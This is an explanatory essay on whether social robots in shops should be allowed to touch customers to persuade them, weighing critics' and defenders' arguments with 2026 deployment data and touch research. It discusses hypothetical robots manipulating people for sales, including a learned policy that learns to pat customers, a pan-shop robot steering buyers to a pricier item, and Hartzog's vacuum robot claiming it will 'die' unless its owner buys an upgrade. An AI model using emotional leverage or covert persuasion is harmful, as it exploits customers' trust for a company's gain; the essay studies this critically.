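# Physical touch from social robots as a means of commercial persuasion

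## Robots that touch people, and where they meet customers

A social robot has a body and is built to interact with people through speech, gesture or touch. Some greet visitors, some keep people company, and a growing number help to sell things. Many have hands, so a company could in principle have one touch a customer to make a sale. Psychologists have reported that people tip, help and agree more often after the person asking touches them briefly, a pattern they call the Midas touch effect. A robot's touch may or may not have a similar effect, and people disagree about whether companies should be free to use it if it does.

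Pepper, a humanoid from SoftBank Robotics, is a typical social robot. It stands 120 cm tall, talks, gestures with both arms and has touch sensors on its hands. In this trade, "humanoid" covers both machines that walk on two legs and machines with a head, a torso and two arms on a wheeled base, which are common in shops.

### Kinds of touch

Social touch is contact that carries a message between two parties, such as a pat, a handshake or a hug. *Hey, robot! An investigation of getting robot's attention through touch* (Lehmann et al., 2022) describes an experiment by Zheng and colleagues with Erica, an android that looks like a woman. Erica touched or patted people on the hand or finger, and the experimenters varied the length and force of the contact to see whether it could convey a particular emotion.

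Functional touch, which researchers often call "instrumental", is contact that a task requires, such as a nursing robot touching a patient's arm to wash it. Non-functional touch, often called "affective", is contact that no task requires, such as the robot patting the same arm to comfort the patient. Chen and colleagues compared the two in a nursing setting, and people responded better to the cleaning than to the comforting. The two kinds of touch differ in purpose, which an onlooker may not be able to see. In a shop, a robot's touch is functional if it brushes a customer's fingers while handing over a bag, and non-functional if it rests its hand on the customer's arm while praising a product.

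It also matters whether the robot or the person initiates the touch. Erica initiates its pats, while PARO, a therapeutic robot shaped like a seal, mostly receives touch from people, whose strokes its sensors register. People who stroke PARO have chosen the contact, which may not be true of someone whose arm a robot pats. Accidents complicate this distinction a little, because a robot in a narrow shop aisle will touch some customers by mistake. When one research team sent a Pepper robot through a crowd, it bumped, pushed and pinched people with no message intended, and 70% of the contacts involved the arms and hands.

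### How a robot touches a person

To pat a person's forearm, a robot has to locate it with cameras and depth sensors, while software plans a path for the hand and corrects it as the person moves. Robots can also use distance to time their response to an approaching hand. Shiomi and colleagues had an android turn its head towards the hand either before or after contact, and people rated the response most highly when the android turned while the hand was still 20 cm away.

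The robot then has to notice contact and keep the force low. Pepper's hand sensors detect only whether contact has happened, so they cannot distinguish a pat from a shove. Lehmann and colleagues fitted a smaller humanoid, the 59 cm Nao, with a skin of 240 pressure-sensitive pads around the hand and wrist. Their software registered a touch when a reading crossed a threshold. A robot can also detect contact through its joints, because an arm that meets resistance needs more torque (turning force) than the movement alone would require. The Pepper in the crowd detected collisions this way and yielded in the direction of the push. A robot that reaches out can use the same signals to stop or give way once pressure or torque passes a set limit.

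In most laboratory studies, a script determines when the robot reaches out. Lehmann et al. asked 54 people to touch a Nao or a Pepper on the hand while it looked away. The robot then made one of four fixed arm movements, leaned back and turned its head towards the person. More people preferred the movements in which the touched hand drew back, though the difference was not statistically significant. In written comments, the Pepper group used "aggressive" and its synonyms more often than the Nao group, mostly for movements in which a hand came forward. The participants were volunteers, some of them friends and family of the experimenters, and they had initiated the touch themselves, so the study only hints at how a shopper might react to a large robot reaching out to touch them.

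Instead of following a script, a robot can use a learned policy, which is a model trained on examples or by trial and reward to choose the next action based on input from cameras and microphones. If the training rewarded sales and a pat were one of the available movements, the model could learn to pat customers when making a recommendation, even if nobody had written that rule.

### How many there are

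Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months (东方财富网, 2026, *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台*). Parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth. Another firm, Omdia, counted 13,318 for all of 2025 (缪, 2026, *具身智能竞争逻辑生变，爱仕达联手智元创新押注真实场景落地*). In August, Counterpoint expected the 2026 total to pass 50,000 (钛媒体, 2026, *机构：2026年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近300%*).

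Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports Counterpoint's figure of more than 22,000 worldwide, Smart Analytics Global's figure of 19,100, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports a fourth estimate, from IDC, of more than 19,000 shipments for China, or 77.9% of the world total, which implies more than 24,000 worldwide. Shipments are clearly rising and the order of magnitude is probably right, but the exact total is uncertain.

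Most humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 were not used for selling. Entertainment, research, education and data collection together accounted for more than 60% of shipments, according to Counterpoint figures reported in 杨 (2026), *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. Guiding visitors and helping shoppers accounted for about 19%, or roughly 4,000 robots.

### Shops and homes in 2026

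The largest sales deployment with detailed public reporting began in September 2026, when ASD, a Chinese cookware maker, put 100 humanoids into 100 of its shops. The robot is the Lingxi X2, a half-size humanoid from AgiBot, which shipped more humanoids than any other company in the first half of the year. According to 证券时报's *智元与爱仕达合作落地 机器人灵犀X2入驻爱仕达百家门店*, the robot greets customers, asks about household size, cooking habits and budget, explains the products, recommends a pan and leads the way to the shelf. Human assistants join in for discounts, stock queries and the final sale. Matching a customer with a product takes 30 seconds, according to 浦东观察's *浦东智造”硅基伙伴，“叩响”大众日常生活大门* (2026). A company advertorial, 新浪家居's *人形机器人进驻爱仕达百家终端* (2026), adds that the robot greets older people, children and young families differently and displays a coupon code for customers to scan.

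星島日報's *AI人形機械人進駐廚具門市 人機協同帶動銷售增長* (2026) credits the robots with about 2.23 million yuan of sales over a three-day trial and reports that takings across the hundred shops rose by 39% on average. It mentions no comparison with similar shops without robots. ASD was also broadcasting live from several shops, the robots were handing out coupons, and the company had launched a trade-in campaign for old pans in the same hundred shops. The trial ended on the eve of the National Day holiday. Any of these, or the novelty of a robot in a cookware shop, could have brought people in. The figures therefore cannot show how much the robots sold or which part of their behaviour led people to buy.

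ASD's own totals need similar care. 中华网's *一口锅与一台机器人的相遇* (2026), a promotional article, lists 95,400 customers received, 48,400 code scans and 2,460 hours of running time. Spread over 100 robots and three days, that is about eight hours a day each, short of the ten that the publicity promised. The article also describes how ASD's chairman, Chen Helin, divides the work. Robots attract, guide and explain, while human staff find out what the customer needs, build trust and close the sale. Chen also plans to spend six months to a year using interactions in the shops to develop a specialised retail model. The company therefore currently leaves the part of selling where a reassuring touch would most naturally occur to people, but it is collecting data that could later change that division.

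In Hong Kong the robots work with less human help. In June 2026, *A New Store in Hong Kong Has No Human Employees* (Landymore, 2026) described plans for a single waterfront shop run by Xiao Gai, a humanoid robot made by the Beijing company Galbot that can start friendly conversations in several languages. By September there were three such shops, open around the clock, according to *Hong Kong's first robot-run convenience stores draw curious shoppers* (CNA, 2026). Customers choose and pay on a tablet or talk to the robot, which then fetches the goods. The Kai Tak branch sells drinks and souvenirs shaped like pineapple buns and taxis, according to *香港首批機器人全自主零售店9月1日營運* (香港中通社, 2026), and Galbot says it has more than 200 robot shops in mainland China. *香港首家机器人全自主零售店即将运营* (谢, 2026) reported that the robot completed an order at the launch without anyone controlling it remotely. Many laboratory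 robots, by contrast, are operated by a hidden person.

Other robot-staffed shops are closer to talking vending machines. Xinhua's *Wheeled robot shop assistants now serve customers in China's Hefei* (2026) reported that four opened in Hefei in August with wheeled humanoids that recognise, pick up and deliver goods. Zerith Robotics, in the same city, has a unit of about ten square metres where a robotic arm chats with customers while they wait and passes items through a pickup window, according to People's Daily Online's *In E China's Hefei, robots break out of the exhibition hall* (2026). The window gives the robot little opportunity to touch customers.

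Other shops sell the robots themselves. *China's robot store boom brings robots closer to consumers* (Yin, Zhang and Li, 2026) describes robot makers opening stores in shopping malls where visitors can interact with robots and buy them. Visitors may well touch the robots, but as users trying out a product.

Some of these purchases are for the home. UBTech, another large Chinese maker, has launched a consumer brand called UWORLD for emotional companionship, education and entertainment. Unlike a shop assistant, a companion robot stays with the customer after the sale. If its maker also charges a subscription or sells add-ons, the robot can suggest an upgrade the morning after its owner hugs it. The hug can affect how the owner responds to the suggestion even though they happen on different days.

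### What companies do with touch, and what they could do

No news agency or company report on these shops describes a robot touching a customer to encourage a purchase. AgiBot does not list touch among the Lingxi X2's tasks, and the robot in the Galbot shops uses its hands to move goods. This does not show that no company uses touch this way, because press reports list tasks but seldom mention gestures. They might not mention a robot that shook hands for a photograph and then offered a coupon.

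For now, selling by touch is best treated as something a company could attempt with robots like those already on its shop floor. Erica has already patted people in a laboratory. The Lingxi X2 can make fine hand movements, recognise what it sees and hold a conversation, which covers much of what a pat requires. It is less clear whether its hands can sense pressure well enough to touch strangers safely all day.

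### The pan-shop case

In a hypothetical case, a customer walks into a shop much like ASD's and tells the robot that the household has four people and a moderate budget. Either of two pans would suit the household, one at 200 yuan and one at 400. The robot recommends the more expensive one and, while speaking, pats the customer's forearm for about a second. The customer did not ask for the pat and had no warning of it. Everything the robot says about the pans is true, and the customer is free to buy the cheaper one or leave.

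The robot in this case is truthful by design, because lying about the pans would be objectionable with or without the pat. The only unusual thing in the case is a robot-initiated, non-functional touch on behalf of a company that earns more if the customer picks the more expensive pan.

The robot's pat works if more customers buy the 400-yuan pan than would have after hearing the same words without a pat. Very little research measures exactly this, so people tend to argue from related studies, such as those on waitresses' touch and tips, or those in which volunteers rate a robot that has touched them. Neither kind of study measures purchases from a robot, and an effect in one setting may shrink or vanish in another.

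If a robot's pat changes which pan a customer chooses, it does so without giving a reason to prefer that pan, which is roughly what critics mean by manipulation. But shops also use music, lighting and smiling staff, and few people think a smile wrongs the customer. Whether the pat is fair depends largely on whether the customer can notice and resist its influence, whether they agreed to be touched, and whether they are, say, a lonely eighty-year-old who comes in mainly to talk to the robot.

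Whether a robot may lawfully touch customers to persuade them varies from country to country, and may depend on consumer law, the law about touching people without permission and new rules for robots. On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry proposed a standard that would require users to agree before intimate physical contact, according to Stan (2026), *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*. A one-second pat on the forearm may or may not count as intimate.

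## The case that a selling robot's touch is manipulation

Critics of the pat in the pan shop object to how it influences the customer, regardless of what the robot says about the pans. They draw on the work of Woodrow Hartzog and Ryan Calo, two American law professors, on how machines and data let companies exploit customers' weak points. They also draw on the work of Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz, of the robotics laboratory at Tufts University, on touch and emotional attachment between people and robots. The lawyers write mainly about commerce and the roboticists about intimacy, so their reasoning may not apply to a pat on a shopper's arm. In *Unfair and Deceptive Robots*, Hartzog (2015) himself considers robots that steer people's choices, which he calls "nudgebots", the least clear area for a regulator, because a sale that exploits emotional attachment is harder to spot than a lie,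 and because people play roles with each other too.

### A false sign of care

People usually take a pat on the arm as a sign of friendliness or concern. A sales robot feels neither, and the company running it wants the sale. If customers respond to the pat as they would to a sincere one, the company profits from a false impression it set out to create. On this argument, the pat manipulates customers as feigned friendship does, even if everything the robot says is true.

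Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) give a full recent statement of this view in *Knowledge Isn't Power*. They describe a robot's smile as a thin façade with no inner state behind it. A robot that holds a person's gaze is only tracking a face, but the person feels attended to. They argue that telling people this may not help much, since audiences grow attached to film characters they know are invented. They concede that researchers often stage demonstrations of robot persuasion to exaggerate the effect.

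Arnold and Scheutz (2017) warn in *The Tactile Ethics of Soft Robotics* that robots whose bodies invite touch may manipulate, deceive or harm people. They want designers to weigh the benefits of touch against the risk of emotional manipulation, and to model any bond with the robot on the one people have with a tool. A reassuring pat from a robot shop assistant instead encourages the kind of bond people have with each other.

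In *Observing Robot Touch in Context*, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) found some evidence that people read goodwill into a robot's touch. They showed 332 Americans a clip of a large two-armed robot helping someone whose computer screen had gone blank. The robot said either "That's OK, I know how to fix this" or "What did you do?", and in half the clips it also touched the person gently on the back. Viewers who saw the touch gave the robot higher ratings for looking out for what mattered to the person, going out of its way to help and trying to be fair. Even when the robot scolded the person, its average fairness rating among women viewers was higher with the touch (3.56 out of 5) than without it (2.67).

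The argument fits less well with viewers' ratings of whether the person's needs and desires were very important to the robot, which is close to asking whether it cared. The kind words raised that rating, but the touch did not. The viewers were also judging someone else's encounter on a screen, and nobody was selling anything.

A defender can reply that adults know a shop robot does not care about them, so its pat deceives them no more than a waiter's "lovely to see you" does. *How to feel about emotionalized artificial intelligence?* (Weber-Guskar, 2021) examines the charge that people who form emotional relationships with machines deceive themselves, and finds it weaker than it first appears. But that defence concerns companions, which need not be selling anything.

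Customers may also not receive the message. In an earlier video study that Lehmann et al. describe, viewers did not rate a stroke from a robot's hand as significantly more pleasant than one from a mannequin's arm or a plastic tube. *Simulating the psychological and neural effects of affective touch with soft robotics* reports a small experiment in which two participants who were uncomfortable with human touch found a robot's touch more acceptable. The researchers suggest that such people can welcome touch that has no social meaning.

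The argument therefore depends on customers taking a selling robot's pat as a sign of care, and responding to it, even though they know a machine is patting them. The video experiment gives this some indirect support, but it does not show that a shopper would feel cared for.

### Testing touches on customers

*Digital Market Manipulation* (Calo, 2014) starts from an idea that the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar put forward in 1999, that companies learn where customers' judgement predictably goes wrong and design prices and contracts around it. For example, they charge $9.99 because people see it as closer to $9 than to $10. Calo calls this "nudging for profit". Advertisements traditionally treat the millions of people they reach much alike. Calo argues that data and networked devices let a company combine that reach with the ability to read individual customers, which a good salesperson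 has but can use with only a few people. He calls this combination "the systemization of the personal".

His example is an advertisement for toothpaste. A company uses software to find out that one shopper follows the crowd and another reacts to scarcity, so it tells the first that the toothpaste is a best seller and the second that supplies are limited. The company does not need to know why a tactic works. If people pay more for silver jewellery after a power cut, it can raise the price after power cuts.

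Robots could extend the method to touch. A company could vary the moment, place and pressure of a pat across its shops, record who bought what, and keep the version that sold most. Hartzog, drawing on Calo, notes that a robot shopping assistant can record every part of a transaction and recognise the customer's face next time. Critics assume that a company can run such tests and will select for sales, whether or not customers get the pan that suits them best. They conclude that each customer faces a gesture refined on thousands of other people to get round customers' judgement, and that tolerating a waiter's pat is no reason to tolerate this one.

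A rough calculation shows why a waiter could not do the same. Suppose that 10% of customers buy an extra without a pat and 12% buy it with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 7,700 customers, half of them patted. A waiter serving 50 tables a day would have to work for five months without a day off and record every touch perfectly. By the company's own count, ASD's hundred robots received enough customers in three days for a dozen such comparisons.

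Knowing something about the individual customer may strengthen the effect. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) reviews experiments in which AI systems persuaded people better after receiving information about them. For instance, systems that had data on people's demographics and perception of risk were more successful at changing those people's views of genetically modified food. These systems used words, so the result applies to touch only by analogy. It is also hard to say what counts as serving the customer. *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics* (2022) argues that robots that learn people's preferences are likely to change them. If so, a company could cite a customer's satisfaction in its defense when its own robot had helped to shape that satisfaction.

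Calo considers the objection that none of this is new. Salespeople have always sized up customers, and shops have long adjusted their layout to sell more. Testing can also help the customer. A company might learn that people dislike being patted by a robot and stop the robot from doing it, and nobody objects to a website that enlarges its text for someone with poor eyesight. Calo accepts that companies have strong reasons to please people, and he would have regulators step in only where the interests of company and customer clearly diverge. His test would allow a robot to learn how best to calm a lost child. In the pan-shop case, however, the interests do diverge, because the company earns more from the 400-yuan pan.

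Another, more practical reply is that a company with a sales target may find it easier and safer to test wording and discounts than touch. Vonschallen and colleagues list limited sensing and motor control among the disadvantages of artificial agents compared with people, and Pepper's crude hand sensors are an example.

The argument depends on the factual claim that differences in touch which a robot can reliably produce also change what people buy. If they do not, a company could run a million trials and find nothing worth keeping, only some chance results that it may mistake for discoveries. Calo expects competition to push companies to try, since a company with scruples may lose business to one without, but he admits that this is somewhat speculative.

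### No fear of a rebuff

Hartzog imagines a future robot vacuum cleaner named Rocco, which has a cute face and a voice and has served a family for years. One day it splutters, looks up at its owner and says that it will die unless he buys a software upgrade. Scheutz, in *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*, describes a similar case in which a hacker takes over a household robot and uses its owner's affection to sell products. He writes that empathy and guilt might prevent this between people, but that the robot will most likely be unable to feel bad about it.

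Critics argue that robots lack the embarrassment that restrains human sellers from touching customers. A customer may flinch, complain or push the hand away, and the risk of being embarrassed limits whom human sellers touch and how often. Robots, in Hartzog's words, are "without shame, fatigue, or internal inconsistency". The customer still feels pressure to be polite, and Calo points out that it is hard to escape a face-to-face sales pitch without being rude. Because the social pressure falls only on the customer, critics conclude that outside rules must replace the restraint that embarrassment provided.

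Berzuk and colleagues argue that people expect anyone who can influence them to be vulnerable to influence in return, and that a robot only appears to meet this expectation. Designers can strengthen that appearance on purpose. Hartzog quotes the creator of BlabDroid, a small cardboard robot that interviews people, as saying that people open up to it because it seems as vulnerable as they are. A robot's physical limits can also add pressure. Berzuk and colleagues describe a robot that can hand over an object but cannot take it back. In a cookware shop, such a robot could leave a customer holding the 400-yuan pan, unable to hand it back to the robot.

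As a remedy, Scheutz proposes building robots with emotional mechanisms of their own, so that they could have feelings about themselves and others. In *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents*, he recognizes that robots unable to communicate emotion will harm people who expect it of them, while robots with genuine emotions might themselves suffer. A cookware company could more simply prohibit its robots from patting customers.

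Defenders of the robot can answer that the restraints on a salesperson now apply to the company instead. A customer who films an unwelcome pat can embarrass a national chain, and engineers can program a robot never to touch anyone who has stepped back. Shame also didn't reliably restrain human salespeople. Hartzog himself cites a 1972 case about a dance-studio business whose teams of salesmen refused to let customers leave the room until they had signed a contract. Customers may also find it easier to refuse a machine, since it has no feelings to hurt.

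The argument depends on whether embarrassment restrains human sellers and whether customers find a robot about as hard to rebuff as a person. On the second question, Berzuk and colleagues cite research in which people complied more with a robot in the room than with an animated character on a screen. This suggests that physical presence matters, but it leaves open whether a shopper would find a robot harder to refuse than a salesman.

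### Small effects over many customers

Customers could hardly notice the influence of a pat that changes one purchase in fifty, and few people would complain about an unnecessary extra costing 20 euros. Calo suggests that regulators have paid little attention to the exploitation of customers' biases partly because each loss is so small. But Hartzog points out that robots are scalable, so one design decision can affect thousands or millions of people. The critics conclude that when a company repeats a pat with a small effect across a whole fleet, regulators should judge the practice by its total effect.

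The following sum is an illustration with invented figures. Suppose that a pat raises the share of customers who buy a 20-euro extra by 2 percentage points, say from 10% to 12%, and that the company's robots have a million encounters:

1,000,000 × 0.02 = 20,000 additional sales

20,000 × €20 = €400,000 in additional revenue

A hundred robots working at the pace of ASD's trial would reach a million customers in about a month. The cost would average only 40 cents per encounter, but it would all fall on 20,000 people who each spend 20 euros they would otherwise have kept.

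But the 400,000 euros is revenue, which is a poor measure of harm. If the extra was worth only 15 euros to each of those 20,000 buyers, they have lost 100,000 euros between them, but if it was worth 25, they have gained 100,000. If the sum were enough to condemn touch, it would also condemn any background music that sold as much. Scale can make an objection to touch more serious, but there has to be some other reason to object. A small effect across so many customers could also lose the company money. If the pat put customers off and sales of the extra fell by half a percentage point, the company would lose 5,000 sales and 100,000 euros. *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (2026), a review of robots that encourage healthy habits, quotes the persuasion researcher B. J. Fogg as saying that a more social technology can "win bigger or lose bigger".

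The sum depends on the 2 percentage points, which stand for a lasting rise in purchases in ordinary shops. *The persuasive power of robot touch* reports a laboratory experiment in which a small Nao robot touched students on the back of the left hand during a counselling session. Nothing was for sale, and a single session cannot show whether an effect would last until a customer's twentieth visit. The CNRS Ethics Committee (2024), which advises France's national research centre, has called for large, long-term studies in realistic settings of how social robots affect people's emotions and decisions. To replace the invented figure with a measured one, such a study would have to record purchases with and without the touch.

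## The case for allowing it

Two groups of people would let the pan-shop robot pat its customers without special restrictions, for different reasons. One group sees a pat on the arm as ordinary manners, which a robot may copy as long as people know it is a robot and can refuse. This group can accept that pats raise sales, since friendly assistants do too. The other group doubts that a pat has much effect and thinks regulators have more urgent work. Both would still hold the company to the laws that apply to everyone, such as those against assault and misleading advertising.

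### A pat as ordinary conduct

Waiters touch diners on the shoulder, hairdressers handle people's heads and nurses hold patients' hands, and few people mind. The psychologist Michael Banissy writes in Behavioral Scientist's *Tips, Clicks, and Charitable Gifts* that most of us would hardly think twice about a waiter's touch, though he leaves open whether a shop should be allowed to use a robot's. Ching (2020) writes in *The effect of interpersonal touch during service recovery* that frontline staff touch customers mainly to build a relationship, which then brings in revenue. The argument for allowing robots to do the same is that if a company may train a waiter to touch customers for this purpose, lawmakers need a special reason to stop it from programming a robot to do so.

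These examples don't support the case equally, because only the waiter's touch is much like the robot's pat. A hairdresser or a nurse usually touches people because the task requires it, and the customer has asked for the haircut.

Research on service staff suggests that customers mind such touches less than staff fear. *Should I Touch the Customer?* (Luangrath, Peck and Gustafsson, 2020) reports five studies of the person doing the touching, four of them with real encounters. People who touched on instruction expected the other person to feel worse and the encounter to be awkward. The recipients did not rate the encounter any worse, and they left higher tips. But the studies also support the critics, because people who touched on instruction were less likely to deal with customers afterwards than people who chose to touch. This suggests that embarrassment, which a robot does not feel, restrains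 human sellers.

Some customers do mind being touched. *Individual Differences in Interpersonal Touch* (Webb, 2014) describes campus tours on which guides touched visitors on the arm. Visitors who were uncomfortable with touch gave both the guide and the university lower ratings afterwards, while the others did not. A good waiter can often tell who would rather be left alone. Advice on the hospitality trade site eHotelier recommends that staff touch only the arm or shoulder, and only when the guest seems in a good mood, and that they be wary when a guest of the opposite sex is eating with a partner. The custom that defenders appeal to therefore includes a lot of judgement about whom not to touch, and a robot without that judgement would not really be following the custom. The same advice is also hard to reconcile with the claim that customers understand what is going on, because it recommends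 a touch so short that guests may not notice it, on the grounds that it will influence them anyway.

A robot could ask before touching someone. *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction*, a scoping review, covers robots that invite contact, for instance by opening their arms and asking for a hug. A person can decline such an invitation by doing nothing. Announcing a touch is less promising. *The persuasive power of robot touch* describes a nursing experiment by Chen and colleagues in which people rejected the touch more strongly when the robot warned them that it was about to rub their arm.

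Law and Scheutz also found that people who watched a robot touch someone trusted it more and found it more comforting, but also more inappropriate. A courteous handshake beforehand made the touch seem even more inappropriate. When people also learned what the robot was designed to do, the touch seemed less appropriate still, and this lowered their trust. This is a problem for the view that honesty about a robot makes its touch acceptable.

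### Robotic nudges

Jason Borenstein, an ethicist, and Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, both at the Georgia Institute of Technology, have examined whether robots may use touch to influence people. They start from the idea of a nudge, which Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made popular. A nudge is an attempt to shape people's behaviour without legal compulsion, leaving them free to choose otherwise. For example, a cash machine that returns the card before it pays out the money nudges people not to forget the card. In *Robotic Nudges*, Borenstein and Arkin imagine a companion robot that taps a parent who is busy working, to point out that their child has been watching television alone for hours. In an interview with Inverse, Arkin compared such a robot to the angel, without the accompanying devil, that sits on a character's shoulder in old films.

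Borenstein and Arkin's best argument for allowing such nudges is that people can control them. A robot's owner can choose which behaviours it may perform, which nobody can do with a human friend. They describe three designs. With "opt in", the robot nudges only after the user turns the setting on. With "opt out", it nudges until the user turns the setting off. With "no way out", the user can avoid the nudges only by no longer using the robot.

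This argument weakens in a shop, because the company owns the robot and chooses the settings. The customer in the pan-shop case has no menu and no warning, so they can object only after the first pat. A shop could offer something closer to opting in, such as a button on the robot's screen that invites a pat, but perhaps few customers would press it.

Borenstein and Arkin have their own reservations. They think a robot's permission to nudge should depend partly on how well it knows the person, just as a parent may offer a child a reward for good behaviour but a stranger may not. They consider it an open question whether robots should tap people at all, even where a person may, because the robot could seem threatening or hurt someone by accident. They also worry about abuse by marketers, and in *Nudging for Good* they add that a company could exploit a companion robot's profile of its user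 to sell things.

The same paper lists ten questions to ask about any nudge, and the robot's pat in the pan shop does badly on several of them. The customer feels the pat but may not know what it is for. It does not engage their reasoning, they cannot prevent it, and it mainly benefits the company. It does better on other questions, since nothing bad happens to a customer who ignores it and a single pat is unlikely to form a habit. Whether the purchase is good for the customer depends on the pan. Borenstein and Arkin do not weight the questions, so the list cannot determine whether the pat is acceptable. But they are inclined to defend nudges that serve the user or other people in need, and little of that defence applies to a cookware company.

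### The health evidence

Other researchers want robots to comfort or motivate people by touching them. *Mapping Embodied Affective Touch Strategies on a Humanoid Robot* (2026) cites work by Willemse and colleagues in which a robot's touch dampened people's physical stress responses and increased their sense of intimacy. In *Socially assistive robots in child healthcare*, children trusted a robot most when they had hugged it. If robot touch does people good, a broad rule against it would deprive them of those benefits.

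The largest body of evidence here is a 2024 meta-analysis, which pools the results of many earlier studies. Packheiser, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review and multivariate meta-analysis of the physical and mental health*, combined 137 studies with 9,617 participants, of which 85 studies dealt with adults and children and 52 with newborns. Each study compared a group that received touch with a group that did not. The measure of effect was Hedges' g:

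g = J × (average of touch group − average of control group) ÷ pooled standard deviation

J is a correction for small samples, slightly below 1, and a positive g means that the touch group did better. The overall g for adults and children was 0.52. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the touch group did better than about 70% of the control group.

The researchers also compared touch from people with touch from objects, a category that includes robots. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

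| Outcome in adults and children | Touch from a person | Touch from an object or robot |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 0.51 (0.38 to 0.64), from 232 results | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.88), from 13 results |
| Mental health | 0.58 (0.43 to 0.73), from 193 results | 0.34 (0.19 to 0.49), from 29 results |

Objects and robots did about as well as people on physical outcomes such as pain. They did less well on mental outcomes such as anxiety, but still had some effect. Ruhr University Bochum's *When and How Does Touch Make a Difference?* (2024) groups robots with objects such as heavy blankets, stuffed animals and body pillows, so these figures are not estimates for robots alone. Because the physical health estimate is based on only 13 results, the true effect of touch from objects and robots could be anywhere from half that of human touch to well above it.

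The wider evidence has weaknesses too. Participants knew whether they were being touched, so some of the benefit may be a placebo effect. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which often means disappointing results went unpublished. According to the supplement by Packheiser and Hartmann (2024), the typical study of adults and children had only a 32% chance of detecting an average-sized effect.

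A pat from a shop robot also differs greatly from the touch these studies tested. Most of the studies used massage, and half the touch sessions for adults and children lasted 20 minutes or more. Packheiser says in the university's announcement that even a short hug has a positive impact, but according to the paper, the effect of very short touches remains unclear because very few sessions lasted under five minutes. Adults benefited as much from touch by unfamiliar people as by friends and family, but the unfamiliar people were health-care professionals, so the result may not apply to a robot shop assistant.

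If a one-second pat from a robot did make shoppers less anxious, defenders could fairly count that as a small benefit, like a free cup of coffee. But that benefit would not show that the robot may use the pat to sell a 400-yuan pan. A massage for pain is meant to help the patient, while the shop's pat is meant to make a sale. A relaxed customer who buys a pan they did not need may be worse off than a tense one who leaves without buying. The pat could even increase sales by relaxing people, if that makes them check the price less carefully. The shop could also provide the comfort without the selling by having the robot pat only people who ask for it, and never while it is recommending something.

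Trust raises the same problem, because a hug that helps a frightened child trust a hospital robot would also help a toy company's robot sell the child's parents a toy. Laura Hoffmann and Nicole Krämer, who ran the counselling experiment with the Nao, suggest in BBC Science Focus' *Future counsellor robots could comfort humans with a simple pat on the hand* that longer and more complex touching might increase people's engagement and compliance. Whether that is desirable depends on what the robot asks people to do.

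### Too weak to single out

People who think a robot's pat hardly matters can point out that attracting customers' attention is much easier than changing what they buy. In *From Metrics to Meaning*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) put a 28 cm talking robot at the entrance of a Japanese bedding shop. Over 12 days they alternated between no robot, the robot alone and the robot on a display stand. The share of passers-by who stopped rose from 0.73% with no robot to 1.50% with the robot and 2.48% with the robot and stand. The share who bought something was 0.084% with no robot, 0.082% with the robot and 0.065% with the robot and stand, differences that chance could easily explain. The robot did not touch anyone, but if a talking robot did not visibly raise sales, one might expect little from a pat.

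The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The three conditions had only 17, 18 and 13 purchases. The researchers would have needed about 28,000 passers-by in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of sales, and they had about 20,000. Many of those who stopped for the robot were children, and the human assistants approached fewer people because they did not want to interrupt. A pat would also come at a different moment, when a customer is already choosing between two pans.

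Touch may also drive shoppers away. *Tense from touch* reports three field experiments on accidental touch between people in shops. The touch made shoppers tense, especially anxious women and shoppers who were embarrassed because others were watching. A humanoid in a cookware shop tends to attract onlookers, so a pat from it could easily embarrass someone. If enough customers dislike being patted, the company will lose sales and stop the practice without a regulator having to intervene.

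This group's best argument is that a regulator with limited staff will probably protect customers better by pursuing lies than by policing touch. Suppose a shop lies about a pan's non-stick coating or invents a "previous price" to make a discount look generous. An inspector can prove the first lie with a laboratory test and the second with old receipts, and every buyer who believed the lie may have lost money. To prove that a robot's pat changed what people bought, the inspector might need records of thousands of customers. A special rule on touch could also restrict useful contact. *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance by a Humanoid Robot* (2026) tested a robot that guided older people by holding their hand, linking arms or supporting the forearm, and a shop might want to offer customers the same help.

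Critics reply that small effects add up across a fleet of robots. Published studies with a weak average result may also understate what customers would eventually face, because a company could test different pats to find the most effective one. The average can also hide differences between people. Only some visitors on Webb's campus tours reacted badly, and a company that learned whom not to touch could avoid most of the lost sales while keeping any gains.

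The reply that small effects add up at scale still depends on touch having some effect. But the argument about priorities is also incomplete, because it is about what a regulator should investigate first, not whether the pat is acceptable. Lawmakers could prohibit the pat and still let inspectors spend most of their time on false claims.

### Where the three views part

The critics and the two groups of defenders disagree on six points.

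| Disputed point | Touch as manipulation | Touch as ordinary conduct | Touch as too weak to matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect: does a human touch change what people do? | Yes, enough to matter over many customers | Perhaps, as a smile does | Slightly and unreliably |
| Transfer: does a robot's touch do the same? | Yes, even when people know it is a machine | It can, if the robot is polite | Probably not, and shoppers may recoil |
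| Mechanism: does it get round judgement? | Yes, it gives no reason to buy | No more than other friendly gestures | It is too weak to override anyone's judgement |
| Consent: can customers agree to it? | Hardly, if they don't know what the touch is for | Yes, if they know it is a robot and can refuse | They can walk away |
| Exposure: who is most at risk? | Lonely or frail people, whom a company could target | People who dislike touch, whom the robot should leave alone | Mostly the people whom false claims already hurt |
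| Law: does it need a special rule? | Yes | No, the rules for human staff will do | No, or at least not yet |

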